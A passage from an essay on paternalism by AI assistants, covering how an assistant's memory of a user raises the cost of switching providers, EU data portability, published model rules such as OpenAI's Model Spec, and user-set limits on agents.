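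As with the order of restaurants on a list, this influence is unavoidable but needn't be paternalistic, since a provider could ask her whether she wants warnings. The reply also doesn't answer the republican objection about who controls the rule, because a company has the same power whether it decides to warn everybody or nobody.

### How memory makes leaving harder

Users lose more by leaving an assistant as it learns more about them. Suppose an assistant's full knowledge of a woman is worth $10 a month to her, and a new assistant would take a year to build up the same knowledge at a steady rate. If she switched, she would lose $10 a month at first and nothing by the end of the year, or about $60 in total.

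If she is looking two years ahead, her provider can make its service worse by up to $2.50 a month before she would gain by switching to a rival that matches the original service. It might show her more adverts or steer her in ways she dislikes. If she could move her data and bring the new assistant up to speed in a month, switching would cost her only about $5, and the provider could make its service worse by no more than 21 cents a month before she would gain by leaving.

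An assistant's memory of a user weakens the objection that paternalists know too little about people's interests, but it also weakens one of the main protections against a bad paternalist, which is the user's ability to leave. An assistant that has known a user for ten years may judge her interests far better than a new one could, so she has a good reason to stay even after its provider has started to take advantage of her. Clients of human advisers have a similar problem, but a human adviser can usually pass the client's file to a successor.

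### Portability, public rules and limits set by users

EU data protection law already gives people the right, in many cases, to get the personal data they have provided to one service in a machine-readable form and move it to another. This would cover a user's remark that they are saving for a car. Regulators' guidance doesn't extend the right to what a company has inferred from such remarks, and those inferences may be the most valuable data a personal assistant has about a user.

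She could ask her old assistant to write down everything it has concluded about her, correct any mistakes, and give the summary to the new one. But the old provider has little reason to make the summary complete, and a portable list of her weaknesses would be worth a lot to an advertiser or a thief. Portability also helps only if she has a better provider to switch to.

Public rules make a provider easier to criticise. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can tell whether a strange answer is a fault or intended, and it has released a set of tests that check whether models follow the spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and the company has made some in response to public comments. But OpenAI's staff give the final approval, so from a republican point of view the public still has no veto over the rules.

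Two additions would make such rules more useful against paternalism. First, providers could give notice before they change a rule that restricts users for their own good, as governments usually do with new laws. Second, an assistant could keep a record, visible to the user, of each time it held back an option or reordered a list for her benefit. She could then object, and if she agreed to share the record, researchers could count how often this happened. Outside auditors would have to check the record, because a provider could leave things out.

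Limits that users set themselves address the problem more directly. In the Model Spec's rules for agents, OpenAI already suggests a written record of which tools an agent may use, how much it may spend and when its permission runs out. Once the permission runs out, the agent must stop until the user confirms a new agreement. A user could add that the agent may remind her about the car once a week, must never hide a restaurant, and may refuse bookings over $40 until June.

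She could switch providers more safely if she could take this record with her, because she wouldn't have to rely on the new assistant's guess about what she had agreed to. The record would also be easier to enforce than a general duty to serve her interests. A court could decide whether an assistant had overspent its limit or hidden a restaurant from her, but it would have much more trouble judging one that kept to every limit and described the expensive restaurants a little less warmly.
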